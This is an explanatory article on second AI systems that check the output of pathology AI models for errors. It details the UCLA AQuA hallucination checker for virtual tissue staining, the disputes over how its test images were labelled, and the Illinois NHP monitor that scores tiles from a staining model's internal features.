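# AI systems that check other AI systems in digital pathology

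## Where AI errors arise in pathology and what a second model can check

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue. For most solid tumours, the pathologist's report settles whether the patient has cancer, which kind, and how aggressive it looks. In digital pathology, a laboratory scans its glass slides, and the pathologist reads the scans on a screen instead of looking down a microscope. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can analyse the same scans. Some find tumour cells or grade a cancer, and newer ones colour the image or draft the report. Some of their mistakes look exactly like correct output. Several research groups have therefore built a second AI system, the checker, to look for errors in the first model's output before a pathologist relies on it. The checker can be a separate model or a monitor attached to the first one.

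### From tissue block to signed diagnosis

To prepare a biopsy from a breast lump, for example, technicians fix the tissue in formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, and cut it into sections so thin that they are nearly transparent. They mount a section on glass and stain it, because a pathologist would see very little without dye. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and other tissue pink. If questions remain after H&E staining, the laboratory can add immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour cells that carry a particular protein.

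*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) describes how a model reads a slide. A scanner takes thousands of small pictures and stitches them into one scan of the entire slide, called a whole-slide image. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology* puts the average at 1.6 billion pixels, which is usually too much for a model to process at once, so software cuts the scan into small tiles. The model reads the tiles and combines the results into one answer for the slide, but this may lose information about how the tissue is arranged across it.

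The pathologist opens the whole-slide image, with or without the AI's output beside it, decides on a diagnosis and signs the report, which goes into the patient's record. Because the treating doctor works from the report and not from the slide, a checker has to run before the pathologist signs.

Virtual staining changes the order of these steps. An AI model takes an image of unstained tissue and generates the image that the dyes would have produced. According to UCLA's *AI Watching AI* (2025), chemical staining takes hours and sometimes a day, while a model takes less than a minute and leaves the tissue intact for other tests. The technique is still being developed for clinical use.

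### Three places where an error can enter

Much of the literature calls these errors hallucinations. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines a hallucination as output that is clinically coherent but factually wrong. The definition includes omissions, so a tumour that the AI leaves out counts as well as one it makes up.

Errors can arise as early as the image. A virtual staining model can add structures that the tissue does not contain and still produce what looks like an excellent stain. UCLA describes the result as tissue from "an entirely imaginary patient". For example, if a model shows healthy tissue in place of the signs of early rejection in a kidney transplant biopsy, the pathologist sees a normal kidney and the patient's treatment stays the same. Because the error alters the evidence, a careful pathologist can reason correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis. If the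 laboratory has skipped the chemical stain, there is no true image for comparison.

In a classification error, the model puts a sound image in the wrong category. In *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots*, Moonemans, Ram and colleagues (2025) gave MedGemma, Google's open medical model, a slide of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. MedGemma cannot take a whole-slide image, so it received a thumbnail of 892 by 892 pixels. Its answers repeatedly included the caveat that it could not assess the margins or describe the cells, but it still gave a benign skin lesion as the diagnosis. On a test set with 218 slides that contained a neoplasm (an abnormal growth, benign or malignant), the larger version of MedGemma recognised 24% of them. The group's own model, ANTONI-α, works from features of the full-resolution scan and found 91%, though 27% of the slides on which it reported a neoplasm had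 none. The thumbnail explains much of the gap, so the comparison puts MedGemma at a disadvantage, but the carcinoma case shows that an AI can give a reassuring diagnosis when it lacks the information to make one.

A wrong grade can also do harm. *Pathology Foundation Models* notes that doctors use the Gleason score for prostate cancer and the Nottingham score for breast cancer when they plan treatment. Bani (2026) warns in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* that models with excellent overall accuracy may fail systematically on rare or aggressive variants of a disease.

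The written report is the third place errors arise. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026) notes that one wrong word, such as "malignant" for "benign", has severe consequences. Subtler errors come from text that claims to describe what is visible on the slide. Moonemans and colleagues asked ANTONI-α about HER2, a protein doctors test for when choosing breast cancer drugs. The slide came from a skin case and was stained only with H&E, which does not make HER2 visible. The model answered that the tumour cells showed HER2 overexpression and described the staining pattern. It also estimated 10 to 15 dividing cells per high-power field in a case whose description called them rare. These were replies to questions, not parts of a full report, but the same HER2 claim in a breast cancer report could lead an oncologist to choose the wrong drug.

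The researchers attribute such inventions partly to the training data, in which a report often describes several slides and stains but the model receives only one slide. Other models make similar errors. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes unstable numbers and overly specific diagnoses in a 2025 report-writing competition that used about 10,500 pairs of slides and reports from five institutions.

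Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. Bani describes how one wrong intermediate result can lead to a fluent but incorrect draft when a language model coordinates several tools. A checker that compares the report with a virtually stained image will miss any error that came from the image itself.

### Four kinds of checker

It helps to ask what a checker has available to compare the output with, since this limits the errors it can find.

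Some checkers read only the output. A language model can search a report for contradictions, such as a left breast in one line and a right breast in the next. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* tested this in radiology by planting errors in copies of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 found 49% of the mislabelled body parts in the MRI reports, and Llama 3.3 found 34%. Both models are old and the researchers did not tune the prompts, so current models may well do better. The main limit would remain, because a report that consistently describes the wrong disease contains very little that such a checker could use to detect the error.

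A checker that uses both the output and the original input can look for mismatches between them. *QCAgent* (2026) presents a system that checks a draft report against a user-written checklist, returns to the whole-slide image to find regions relevant to the gaps, and revises the draft. AQuA, which checks virtual stains, also uses the unstained image given to the staining model.

What a checker can catch depends on the input it gets. To train ANTONI-α, Moonemans and colleagues used the language model Gemma 3 to turn pathology reports into questions and answers, then used Gemma 3 again to grade the results against the same reports, which removed 1.1% of them. Because the grader had the reports but not the slides, it could not detect when a report described tissue from a different slide. The researchers describe this mismatch as a substantial problem in their data.

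Other checkers examine the first model's internal features, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) is based on the hypothesis that these numbers contain early signs of a hallucination in a staining model. A monitor of this type doesn't need a second reading of the tissue, but it must have access to the first model's internal features, which a hospital using a closed commercial product may not have.

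The last approach is to have a second model diagnose the same whole-slide image without the first model's answer. The system raises an alarm when the two diagnoses differ. Some developers run several models on the same input (an ensemble) and treat disagreement among them as a sign of possible error. This approach doesn't require access to the first model's internals, and it can catch a confident, well-written mistake. It fails when the models make the same mistake, which may happen more often than chance would suggest if their training was similar.

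### Checking an AI and checking a human

More often, the pathologist makes the diagnosis and AI acts as a safety net by giving a second opinion. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* lists second opinions among the benefits of AI, along with continuous monitoring of results across cases and pathologists. Bani reports that AI assistance has raised pathologists' accuracy in reader studies.

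Software that is good at catching pathologists' errors will not necessarily be good at catching another model's errors, because the catch rate depends on both the checker and the source of the errors. A tired pathologist may overlook a tiny deposit of tumour in a lymph node, and software complements the pathologist well because it does not tire. But if a classification model fails because a new scanner renders the dyes in slightly different colours, a second model may fail for the same reason.

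When AI checks a pathologist, a trained person has already read the slide, but when AI checks AI, the pathologist may first see the case with an AI answer attached and no error flagged. Bani warns that readers can follow wrong prompts uncritically, particularly under workload pressure, and recommends recording the pathologist's own impression before showing the AI's suggestion.

### Catch rate, false alarms and rare errors

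In a hypothetical example, a first model classifies 10,000 slides and gets 200 of them wrong. A second model, the checker, goes through all 10,000 outputs and flags those it classifies as unreliable, meaning that nobody should use them without review. The checker's catch rate (sensitivity) is the share of errors that it flags. With a 90% catch rate, it flags 180 of the 200 errors and misses 20. Its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) is the share of correct outputs that it flags. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs.

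Of the 670 flagged outputs, 180 (27%) are actual errors. If the laboratory withholds the AI's answer on all 670 and sends those slides to a pathologist, this is called deferral. The remaining 9,330 outputs contain 20 errors, about one in 467, compared with one in 50 for the first model alone. Deferral could be well worth it, depending on how long the 670 extra readings take.

The 27% is not a property of the checker alone. Write p for the first model's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is then

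c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p)).

With c at 90% and f at 5%, only the number of errors changes in the following table.

| First-model errors in 10,000 slides | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |

The top row shows what a researcher would get from a test set in which half the cases are errors. The bottom row shows the same checker on a very good first model, where a pathologist works through about 28 false alarms for each real error flagged. A better first model therefore makes each flag less likely to be right, unless the false-alarm rate also falls. The error rate also varies between sites. According to Bani, a model's sensitivity usually changes by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points at a new site, so a hospital cannot adopt another hospital's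 figure for how many flags are real.

A single accuracy figure is even less useful. The checker in the example judges 94.9% of the 10,000 outputs correctly, while one that never flagged an output would score 98%.

A laboratory cannot rely on the first model to defer on its own. In *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026) had ChatGPT 5.0 and a second web-browsing agent, Surfer, examine 35 veterinary slides. Given only the slides, ChatGPT got two diagnoses right and a pathologist got 30. Neither agent declined to answer in any case. Training can partly change this. ANTONI-α, whose training included questions that cannot be answered from a slide, refused to guess a gene mutation even when the researchers pressed it, but it still invented the HER2 result.

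### Dangerous errors and harmless ones

The error counts so far treat all errors as equally serious, which is clinically wrong. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read radiology reports with planted mistakes and logged 1,582 errors, of which they marked only 29% as clinically significant. The abdominal reports had more errors than the chest reports (841 against 741) but fewer significant ones (198 against 262). Similarly, in *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, one pathologist noted minor hallucinations in 7 of 20 AI-drafted reports but still rated 17 of the 20 as perfect.

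Aubreville and colleagues counted different types of error separately. When they gave the agents a pathologist's written description instead of the slide, ChatGPT and Surfer each reached the right diagnosis in 24 of 35 cases. ChatGPT confused benign with malignant three times and named the wrong subtype once, while Surfer confused benign with malignant twice and named the wrong subtype six times. The agents were equally accurate but made a different mix of errors, though the counts are far too small to rank them.

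Two checkers with the same catch rate can also miss very different errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 errors in the invented example are cancers that the first model called benign, and the other 180 are mix-ups between benign conditions that need no treatment. One checker could catch all 180 mix-ups but none of the cancers, while another could catch all 20 cancers and 160 mix-ups. Both would have a catch rate of 90%. To tell them apart, a laboratory needs the catch rate on just the cancers the first model missed. Twenty cases are too few to measure that well, because a checker that flagged 18 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

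## AQuA, a checker for virtually stained images

AQuA, short for autonomous quality and hallucination assessment, checks virtually stained images before a pathologist reads them. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe building it at UCLA and testing it on kidney and lung biopsies. AQuA checks each image tile by tile and needs no chemically stained image for comparison. On kidney tissue, it separated acceptable from unacceptable images with 99.8% accuracy. The meaning of that figure for hospital use depends mainly on how the researchers decided which test images were unacceptable.

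### Realistic and unrealistic hallucinations

Huang and colleagues sort the errors of staining models by whether an expert would notice them. Unrealistic hallucinations look like faults, such as blurred areas, folds or patches in the wrong colour. Technicians and pathologists know these well because glass slides have similar defects. Realistic hallucinations look like properly stained tissue, but the model might have put tumour cells into benign tissue or added dividing cells that would raise a tumour's grade.

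The training method helps explain why such errors look convincing. The UCLA staining model is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real stains. The staining network is trained both to match the true stain and to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. An image that looks like typical lung tissue can therefore pass the discriminator even if it doesn't match the patient's actual tissue.

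Among the lung tiles, Huang and colleagues found cells that looked like abnormal cell divisions, a connective tissue change that can suggest several benign and malignant growths, and heavy black pigment that would point to smoking. Chemical stains of the same spots showed normal cells, normal connective tissue and very little pigment.

Omissions can be just as misleading. In tissue from one lung transplant patient, the chemical stain showed a dense infiltrate of immune cells, a sign of possible organ rejection. One poorly trained staining model gave the tissue odd colours and blurred nuclei, so the image was plainly unfit for diagnosis. Another produced a stain that looked good but left out many of the lymphocytes, the immune cells that pointed to rejection. The researchers inferred that a pathologist could have read that image as "non-rejection", though they do not claim that anyone did.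 AQuA flagged the output of both models, while a well-trained model produced images that agreed with the chemical stain.

A laboratory cannot count on expert inspection to catch realistic errors. *HistDiT* (2026) describes a model that generates stains for the breast cancer protein HER2. Immunologists from Cancer Research Malaysia could not consistently tell the generated tiles from real ones, which the paper takes as evidence of a faithful stain. This is good evidence that the stain looks right, but it also means that an expert would get little warning from the image if the HER2 signal were wrong.

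### How AQuA checks a tile

Unstained tissue glows faintly under ultraviolet light. A microscope records this autofluorescence, and the staining network turns the recording into an H&E image. To train the network, the UCLA researchers imaged unstained sections, had the same sections chemically stained, and aligned the two sets of images pixel by pixel. This gave them 1,054 image pairs for kidney and 1,068 for lung. They also trained a second network to generate autofluorescence images from H&E images.

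AQuA runs these two networks in a loop. Call the staining network F, the reverse network B, the measured autofluorescence image x₀, and the virtual stain that needs checking y₀. AQuA then computes

x₁ = B(y₀), y₁ = F(x₁), x₂ = B(y₁), y₂ = F(x₂),

and so on. The number of image pairs in the sequence is T. With T = 5, AQuA ends up with five autofluorescence images and five stained ones, and only x₀ is a measurement of the tissue.

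The procedure resembles translating a sentence into another language and back several times. If y₀ is a faithful stain, x₁ = B(y₀) should look much like x₀, and later rounds should change little. If y₀ lacks a nucleus that the tissue contains, B has no information about that nucleus, so x₁ differs from x₀. Further rounds increase the difference, making it easier for a classifier to detect.

To score the tile, AQuA passes all ten images through ResNet-50, an image network trained on ordinary photographs, and extracts a list of features from each. A small classifier combines the features from all rounds into one score. The researchers trained ten of these classifiers, which differed only in their random starting values, and kept the combination that worked best on validation data, which was four for kidney and five for lung. They call this majority voting, but AQuA averages the scores and compares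 the result with a threshold. Before running the test, the researchers fixed the threshold at the value where the combined classifiers caught every bad image in the validation set, 0.5253 for kidney and 0.6263 for lung.

The panel of classifiers matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues' preprint lists results for different numbers of rounds and classifiers. A single kidney classifier with T = 5 had a catch rate of 100% and an accuracy of 46.15%, the same figures a checker would get by flagging all 988 test images. A threshold that catches everything in a small validation set can evidently perform very poorly on new patients, and averaging several classifiers makes this less likely.

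The loop adds less. Without looping, a panel of five, which works only from x₀ and y₀, reached 98.4% accuracy on kidney and 96.6% on lung. With the loop at T = 5, the same panel reached 99.6% and 98.1%. Most of the bad images in this test were recognisable without the loop, but for lung it cut missed images from 14 to 5 and false alarms from about 70 to 42.

### Results on kidney and lung tissue

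The counts below follow from the sizes of the test sets and the accuracy and catch rate that Huang and colleagues report.

| | Kidney | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test | 3 | 1 |
| Separate tiles of tissue | 76 | 268 |
| Virtually stained images | 988 | 2,412 |
| Images labelled bad | 456 | 1,072 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Catch rate | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Bad images missed | 1 | 5 |
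| False alarms | 1 | 42 to 49 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 3.1% to 3.7% |

Huang and colleagues give the size of the kidney test set as about 2,100 images in their results section but 988 in their methods, where 2,100 is the size of the training and validation set. The percentages in their table of settings work out to whole numbers of images only if the test set had 988. For lung, the main text gives an accuracy of 97.8%, but the table gives 98.1% for the same settings, a difference of seven false alarms.

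The test used far fewer distinct tissue samples than the number of images suggests. The 988 kidney images come from 76 tiles, each stained by 13 versions of the staining model. The lung images come from 268 tiles of a single patient's slide, each stained about nine times. Data from one patient cannot show how much the catch rate or the false-alarm rate varies between patients, and data from three patients can show only a little.

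The choice of patients also limits the results. The kidney samples came from people with diseases other than tumours, and the lung samples came from transplant recipients being checked for rejection. The tests therefore provide no evidence on whether AQuA would detect invented tumour cells, one of the dangers the researchers name.

### What counted as a bad image

Huang and colleagues labelled images according to the state of the model that produced them, without comparing each test image with its chemical stain to check for hallucinations. During training, software saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every pass through the data. The researchers classed early checkpoints with high error on the validation data as poor and late checkpoints with low error as good, and left out the checkpoints in between. They labelled every image from a poor checkpoint as bad and every image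 from a good one as acceptable.

Ji-Hun Oh's group at the University of Illinois objects to this labelling in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*. They accept that poorly trained models hallucinate more often but point out that well-trained models hallucinate too. A hospital would install only a well-trained model, so any hallucination it met would come from the kind of model whose images the UCLA test always counted as acceptable. The 99.8% catch rate is therefore the share of images from undertrained models that AQuA flagged. The test cannot show whether the rate would be higher or lower for the occasional errors of a well-trained model.

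The labels can also understate AQuA's accuracy. If a good checkpoint left out a group of nuclei and AQuA flagged the tile, the test counted the flag as a false alarm. Some of the 42 to 49 false alarms on lung tissue may have been correct flags.

The comparison with pathologists depends on the same labels. Three board-certified pathologists each examined 200 kidney and 200 lung tiles, half of them from poor checkpoints. They scored the staining of the nuclei, the cytoplasm and the space between cells, and passed or failed each tile. The researchers kept the tiles on which all three agreed, 127 for kidney and 99 for lung. Of these, AQuA accepted all 125 from good checkpoints and rejected all 101 from poor ones. The pathologists passed nearly all of the 125, but also some of the 101. Huang and colleagues conclude that AQuA's accuracy is "superhuman".

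The paper's abstract reports 98.5% agreement between AQuA and pathologists, but that figure covers only the 66 kidney tiles made by good checkpoints. AQuA and the pathologists disagreed more on tiles from poor checkpoints, and the researchers count those disagreements as errors by the pathologists.

That may be unfair to the pathologists. The researchers asked them whether the stain was acceptable, but trained AQuA to recognise the output of poor checkpoints. If a poor checkpoint happened to stain a tile correctly, a pathologist who rightly passed it was wrong according to the label. AQuA also had the autofluorescence image, which the pathologists did not. And because the researchers required a unanimous verdict, they removed just over half of the lung tiles, including any on which one pathologist noticed a problem that the other two missed.

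Some of the disagreements count in AQuA's favour. Huang and colleagues compared several of the disputed tiles with their chemical stains. In two kidney examples, the virtual stain lacked nuclei in the glomeruli (the kidney's filters) and in the tubules. In a lung example, it showed several kinds of cell too faintly. The pathologists had passed these images and AQuA had rejected them. A board-certified pathologist had also confirmed the sorting of checkpoints into good and poor. AQuA can therefore catch realistic hallucinations that experts miss, but a few examples are not enough to show how often it does so.

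The Illinois group would label each image by its similarity to the chemical stain, but this also has problems. Huang and colleagues calculated three common similarity measures for their images and found that the values for good and poor checkpoints overlapped heavily. They conclude that such measures cannot detect changes that affect how the tissue is interpreted, such as a missing cell. This is plausible, because losing a few nuclei changes very few pixels. But the values could also overlap because many tiles from poor checkpoints were nearly right. To settle this, pathologists would have to compare each virtual stain with the chemical stain of the same tile and mark the differences that could change a diagnosis.

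### Tests on unfamiliar errors

Huang and colleagues tested whether AQuA had only learned to recognize images from an unfinished staining model by using a model that failed for a different reason. They trained it on only 66 of the kidney image pairs, so it fitted those well but did badly on new tissue. Its images were blurry and lacked a large share of the nuclei, unlike anything in AQuA's training data. AQuA still distinguished all of them from the images of a well-trained model.

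The researchers also tested the kidney version of AQuA on lung tissue and the lung version on kidney tissue. The two organs look different, and the team used a different microscope to image each. AQuA caught 98.9% of the bad images. A catch rate is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier can catch every bad image by flagging everything, as the single kidney classifier did. The result still suggests that AQuA does not depend on the appearance of one organ.

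These tests address part of the Illinois objection by showing that AQuA responds to more than the marks of interrupted training. But in all of them, the bad images came from a model that stained badly in general, and a rare error by an otherwise reliable model is harder to find.

The tests on chemically stained slides avoid the labelling problem, because pathologists decided which slides were bad. Huang and colleagues retrained AQuA on 100 images of chemically stained lung tissue and tested it on 220 others. AQuA classified all 220 correctly, while TransMIL, another network that analyses slides, classified 68.2% correctly after training on the same images. The pathologists had scored the slides from 1 to 4, and the researchers used only those that averaged above 3 or below 2, so the test had no borderline cases.

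The researchers then tested AQuA on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals. A pathologist labelled 677 lung slides, and the researchers excluded 216 on which the faults did not overlap with large areas of tissue. They adjusted AQuA with 10 well-stained slides and tested it on 989 images from the rest, which came from 49 sites. Its accuracy was 87.6%.

This is the result closest to hospital conditions, since it involves many sites and human labels. The fall from 99.8% has several possible causes. The sites prepared and stained their tissue differently, and the researchers did not adjust the two networks in the loop. These slides also had no autofluorescence measurement, so AQuA had to generate x₀ from the stained image and had no direct measurement of the unstained tissue. The faults were ordinary ones, such as damaged preparations and blur, so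 87.6% does not estimate how well AQuA would catch hallucinations at a new hospital. Still, the fall shows that performance can drop considerably at new sites, and Huang and colleagues call adjustment to them essential.

### How independent the checker is

LabMedica's *New technology autonomously detects AI hallucinations in digital pathology* describes AQuA as operating independently from the original staining model. This is true in the limited sense that AQuA needs only the images, not access to that model's internal features, and uses the same F in the loop whichever model produced y₀.

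But F is itself a staining model. The researchers chose its checkpoint for having the lowest validation error, after visual inspection supervised by pathologists. The models that AQuA evaluated had the same design as F, and most were trained on the same image pairs. The reverse network also depends on F, because its training rewarded autofluorescence images that F could turn back into the correct stain. The classifiers were also trained on tissue used to train the staining networks.

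A hospital would want the best checkpoint for its own staining, which would make the first model and F the same network. If this network tended to omit lymphocytes that lie close together, the virtual stain y₀ would lack them, B would generate an autofluorescence image without them, and F would produce another stain without them. The stained images would agree, and only the difference between x₀ and x₁ could reveal the error. The classifiers receive x₀, so they might catch it. The kidney result does not cover this case, because F was a different checkpoint from those that had produced the images.

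One of AQuA's errors suggests how a shared gap in training data can affect both the staining model and AQuA. AQuA accepted a virtually stained lung tile that all three pathologists rejected. The tile consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, with a few scattered lymphocytes. Huang and colleagues attribute the error to AQuA's training data, in which red blood cells were rare. For lung, those data were a subset of the staining model's training data, so the staining model had probably been trained on few such tiles too.

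The harm in this case would have been small, because bleeding during a biopsy can leave such areas and pathologists usually ignore them. The tile came from a good checkpoint, so AQuA was right to accept it by the training-state label, and it is one of the 59 lung tiles in the comparison on which AQuA had a perfect score. But Huang and colleagues also describe it as the one false negative against the pathologists' consensus, which is a standard much closer to what a hospital cares about.

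### False alarms across a whole slide

A pathologist diagnoses from a whole slide, so a false-alarm rate of 3% per tile adds up. In the lung test, five good checkpoints each stained the same 268 tiles, and AQuA raised 42 to 49 false alarms in total. That is an average of eight to ten for each virtually stained copy of the slide, even though every tile counted as acceptable.

If f is the false-alarm rate and n the number of tiles, the expected number of false alarms on a good slide is f × n. If the tiles were independent, the chance of no false alarms would be (1 − f)ⁿ. With the lung figures, that chance is at most about one in 5,000. At the kidney rate of one in 532, a slide with 1,000 tiles would have about two false alarms on average and a 15% chance of none. These figures are rough because neighbouring tiles resemble each other, so false alarms probably cluster on some slides, and because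 a rate based on one false alarm could easily be several times too low or too high.

The number of false alarms per slide also depends on the slide's size. An average whole-slide image has 1.6 billion pixels, or about 1,500 tiles of the size used for lung, though some would be blank glass. At the false alarm rate for lung, 1,500 tiles of good tissue would produce around 50 false alarms.

A hospital would therefore need a rule for deciding from the flagged tiles whether to accept a slide. If a single flag were enough to fail a slide, hardly any lung slide would pass. But if the hospital allowed ten flags, it could miss a hallucination confined to three or four tiles, and those might be the tiles with signs of transplant rejection. Huang and colleagues tested AQuA on virtually stained tiles but did not test such a rule.

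They do offer some help with finding the problem, because they can produce heat maps that mark which parts of a tile influenced the score most. In the published examples, these parts were a broken area of tissue, a hollow with a noisy autofluorescence signal and a scrap of leftover tissue. At least for faults of this kind, a technician could use the map to see quickly whether a flag concerned anything important.

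A laboratory can also resolve a flag by staining the intact section chemically. Huang and colleagues estimate that H&E staining takes 30 to 60 minutes in an automated stainer. That delay is reasonable for an occasional slide, but if most slides needed chemical staining, the laboratory would lose much of the time virtual staining was meant to save.

The Illinois group also objects that the loop is slow, because it has to run both networks several times for every tile, and that a developer who has no reverse network must train one. Huang and colleagues report a time of one to two seconds per tile, which is 4.5 to 9 minutes for the 268 lung tiles and 25 to 50 minutes for 1,500 tiles. A laboratory could shorten this by processing tiles in parallel. Each network takes only a few milliseconds per image, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than the false alarms.

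### Judging a whole staining model

Huang and colleagues also built a version called M-AQuA for deciding whether a laboratory should use a staining model at all. A laboratory could run it before approving a model and again from time to time, for example after changing its microscope or the way it prepares tissue.

M-AQuA takes a set of N images from the model, gets AQuA's score for each, and compares the average with a threshold β. To find β, the researchers fitted one bell curve to the scores of bad training images and another to those of good ones, after a standard logarithmic rescaling of the scores. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, β is the point where the two curves have the same height:

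log σ₁ + (β − μ₁)² / (2σ₁²) = log σ₂ + (β − μ₂)² / (2σ₂²).

One test of M-AQuA used ten lung staining models, five good and five poor, and repeated the random choice of images 100 times. Two images per model were enough to separate the groups completely, and larger sets made the averages more stable. In a further test on kidney tissue, M-AQuA correctly sorted 20 good models, 20 that had stopped training early and 20 that had trained on too few images.

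The objection to the labels is much weaker for M-AQuA, because training state is a sensible label for a tool that classifies models as well or poorly trained. The test was still easy, because the researchers had removed the borderline checkpoints. A model that has drifted slightly after a scanner change may resemble those checkpoints more than an obvious failure.

Averaging also limits what M-AQuA can find. Suppose a staining model works well on 99 tiles out of 100 but loses the lymphocytes on the other one. Its average score would be almost as high as a perfect model's, and a sample of 20 tiles would probably not include the bad one. M-AQuA is therefore suited to detecting a model that generally performs badly. Catching a rare, realistic hallucination still requires checking individual tiles, and the evidence for AQuA is weaker at that level.

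### Since publication

Huang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in April 2024 and published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2025. As of October 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have published a replication, and AQuA does not appear to be in routine clinical use. CNSI, the UCLA institute that helped lead the work, says the technology "paves the way" for widespread clinical adoption of AI in pathology. UCLA has applied for a patent that names three of the researchers as inventors.

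The wait is partly because AQuA needs a virtual staining model to check, and these models have not yet reached the clinic. *HistDiT* leaves diagnostic grading by board-certified pathologists to future studies. HKUST's *Generative AI for misalignment-resistant virtual staining to accelerate histopathology workflows* (2026) presents a method for training staining models on imperfectly aligned images, and it also lists tumour detection and grading as future work.

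The UCLA group has released part of its test images and its labels for the TCGA slides, which another laboratory could use to repeat some of the measurements. To test AQuA on a finished staining model's own mistakes, the laboratory would need virtual and chemical stains of the same tissue from many more than four patients.

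## A monitor that reads the staining model's internal features

The Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP) checks a staining model using its internal features, the numbers the model computes between input and output, whereas AQuA uses the input and output images themselves. Ji-Hun Oh's group at the University of Illinois, which disputes AQuA's labels, first posted the method in 2024 and has since revised the paper. NHP scores every virtually stained tile so that a laboratory can reject the most doubtful ones. In the group's tests, its ranking of tiles was on average about halfway between a random order and a perfect one, and better than the ranking from an ensemble of ten staining models.

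### How NHP scores a tile

A staining model processes a tile in a series of layers, each with its own features. Oh and colleagues expect these features to differ between tiles the model stains badly and tiles it stains well.

To set up NHP, a developer takes a few thousand of the model's training tiles, which have chemical stains, and measures how closely each virtual stain matches the chemical one. NHP removes the tiles with the worst matches and stores the features of the rest in a bank. For a new tile, NHP takes the tile's features from the same layer and finds the most similar entries in the bank, which doesn't require a chemical stain of that tile.

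Written so that a higher score means more doubt, the formula is

S(z) = dₖ(z) × ‖z‖ᵞ

Here z is the new tile's list of features, dₖ(z) is its distance from the k nearest entries in the bank, and ‖z‖ is the overall size of the features. The exponent γ sets how much that size affects the score. For a tile at a distance of 6 from its neighbours, if γ is −1, the score is 3 when the features have size 2, and 2 when they have size 3. If γ is 0, size has no effect and the score is 6 in both cases.

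The best settings differ from one staining model to the next. NHP therefore sets aside a quarter of the calibration tiles, tries many combinations of layer, k, γ and amount of pruning, and keeps the combination that ranks those tiles best. Features from the last layer before the output usually worked best, and those from the middle of the network never did.

The pruning is necessary because a staining model hallucinates even on its own training tiles. If the bank still contained the features of badly stained tiles, a new tile with the same fault would lie close to them and get a low score. Oh and colleagues let the software remove none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the tiles, and it always removed three quarters.

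### Unusual inputs and hallucinations

NHP resembles a common kind of monitor that flags out-of-scope inputs, meaning images unlike those in the training data. Oh and colleagues argue that such monitors look for the wrong thing, because a model can hallucinate on ordinary images and doesn't always hallucinate on unusual ones.

Detecting that a tile lies outside the training data is not sufficient, because the model may still stain it correctly. This can happen when a tile is slightly blurred or has unfamiliar colours. The group shows an example of a corrupted input that did not affect the stain. A monitor that flagged every such tile would raise false alarms on good images.

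Models also hallucinate on familiar tissue. The input may not contain enough information to determine what the stain should show. For example, two tiles can look alike in H&E but differ in their HER2 stain. The staining model has to colour both, and an out-of-scope monitor would flag neither.

Unlike these monitors, NHP counts only tissue that the model stained well as normal. It still cannot distinguish the two HER2 tiles if their features are the same. At best, it can flag both as the kind of tile that the model often gets wrong.

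### Hallucination Rejection Preference

The Illinois group compares monitors using a measure called Hallucination Rejection Preference (HRP). HRP is a laboratory's gain from rejecting the tiles that a monitor rates least reliable, divided by the gain it would get with a perfect monitor.

Take 100 tiles, 20 of them badly stained, and suppose the laboratory rejects 20. Random rejection would remove four of the bad tiles on average, and a perfect monitor would remove all 20. A monitor that removes 12 scores

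(12 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 50%.

HRP combines this comparison across every number of tiles a laboratory might reject, and it uses graded image quality instead of sorting images into good and bad. A score of 0% means the monitor does no better than chance, 100% means it ranks the tiles perfectly, and a negative score means it tends to reject the better images.

In the example, 50% corresponds to a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A published HRP does not convert directly to one pair of rates, because it covers every possible threshold. A hospital would have to choose one threshold and measure both rates on its own slides.

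AQuA reached 99.8% accuracy at telling poorly trained models from well-trained ones. NHP had to rank the images of a single finished model, which is harder and closer to what a hospital needs, so its HRP of about 50% doesn't mean it is worse than AQuA.

### Results on 140 staining models

Oh and colleagues tested NHP on seven staining tasks. One generates H&E images from images of unstained prostate tissue taken with a laser technique. Two use images of kidney tumours in which a fluorescent dye marks the nuclei to generate stains for CD3 and CD8, proteins that identify types of immune cell. The other four turn H&E images of breast cancer into stains for ER, PR, HER2 and Ki67, proteins that help doctors choose a treatment. For each task, the group trained two designs of staining model ten times each from different random starting values (seeds), which gave 140 models.

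| Checker | Average HRP |
|---|---|
| NHP | 52.4% |
| Ensemble of ten staining models | 42.4% |
| Ensemble of four staining models | 13.3% |
| Verdict of the discriminator | −0.7% |
| Round-trip error, measured in features (breast only) | −3.8% |
| Round-trip error, measured in pixels (breast only) | 3.3% |

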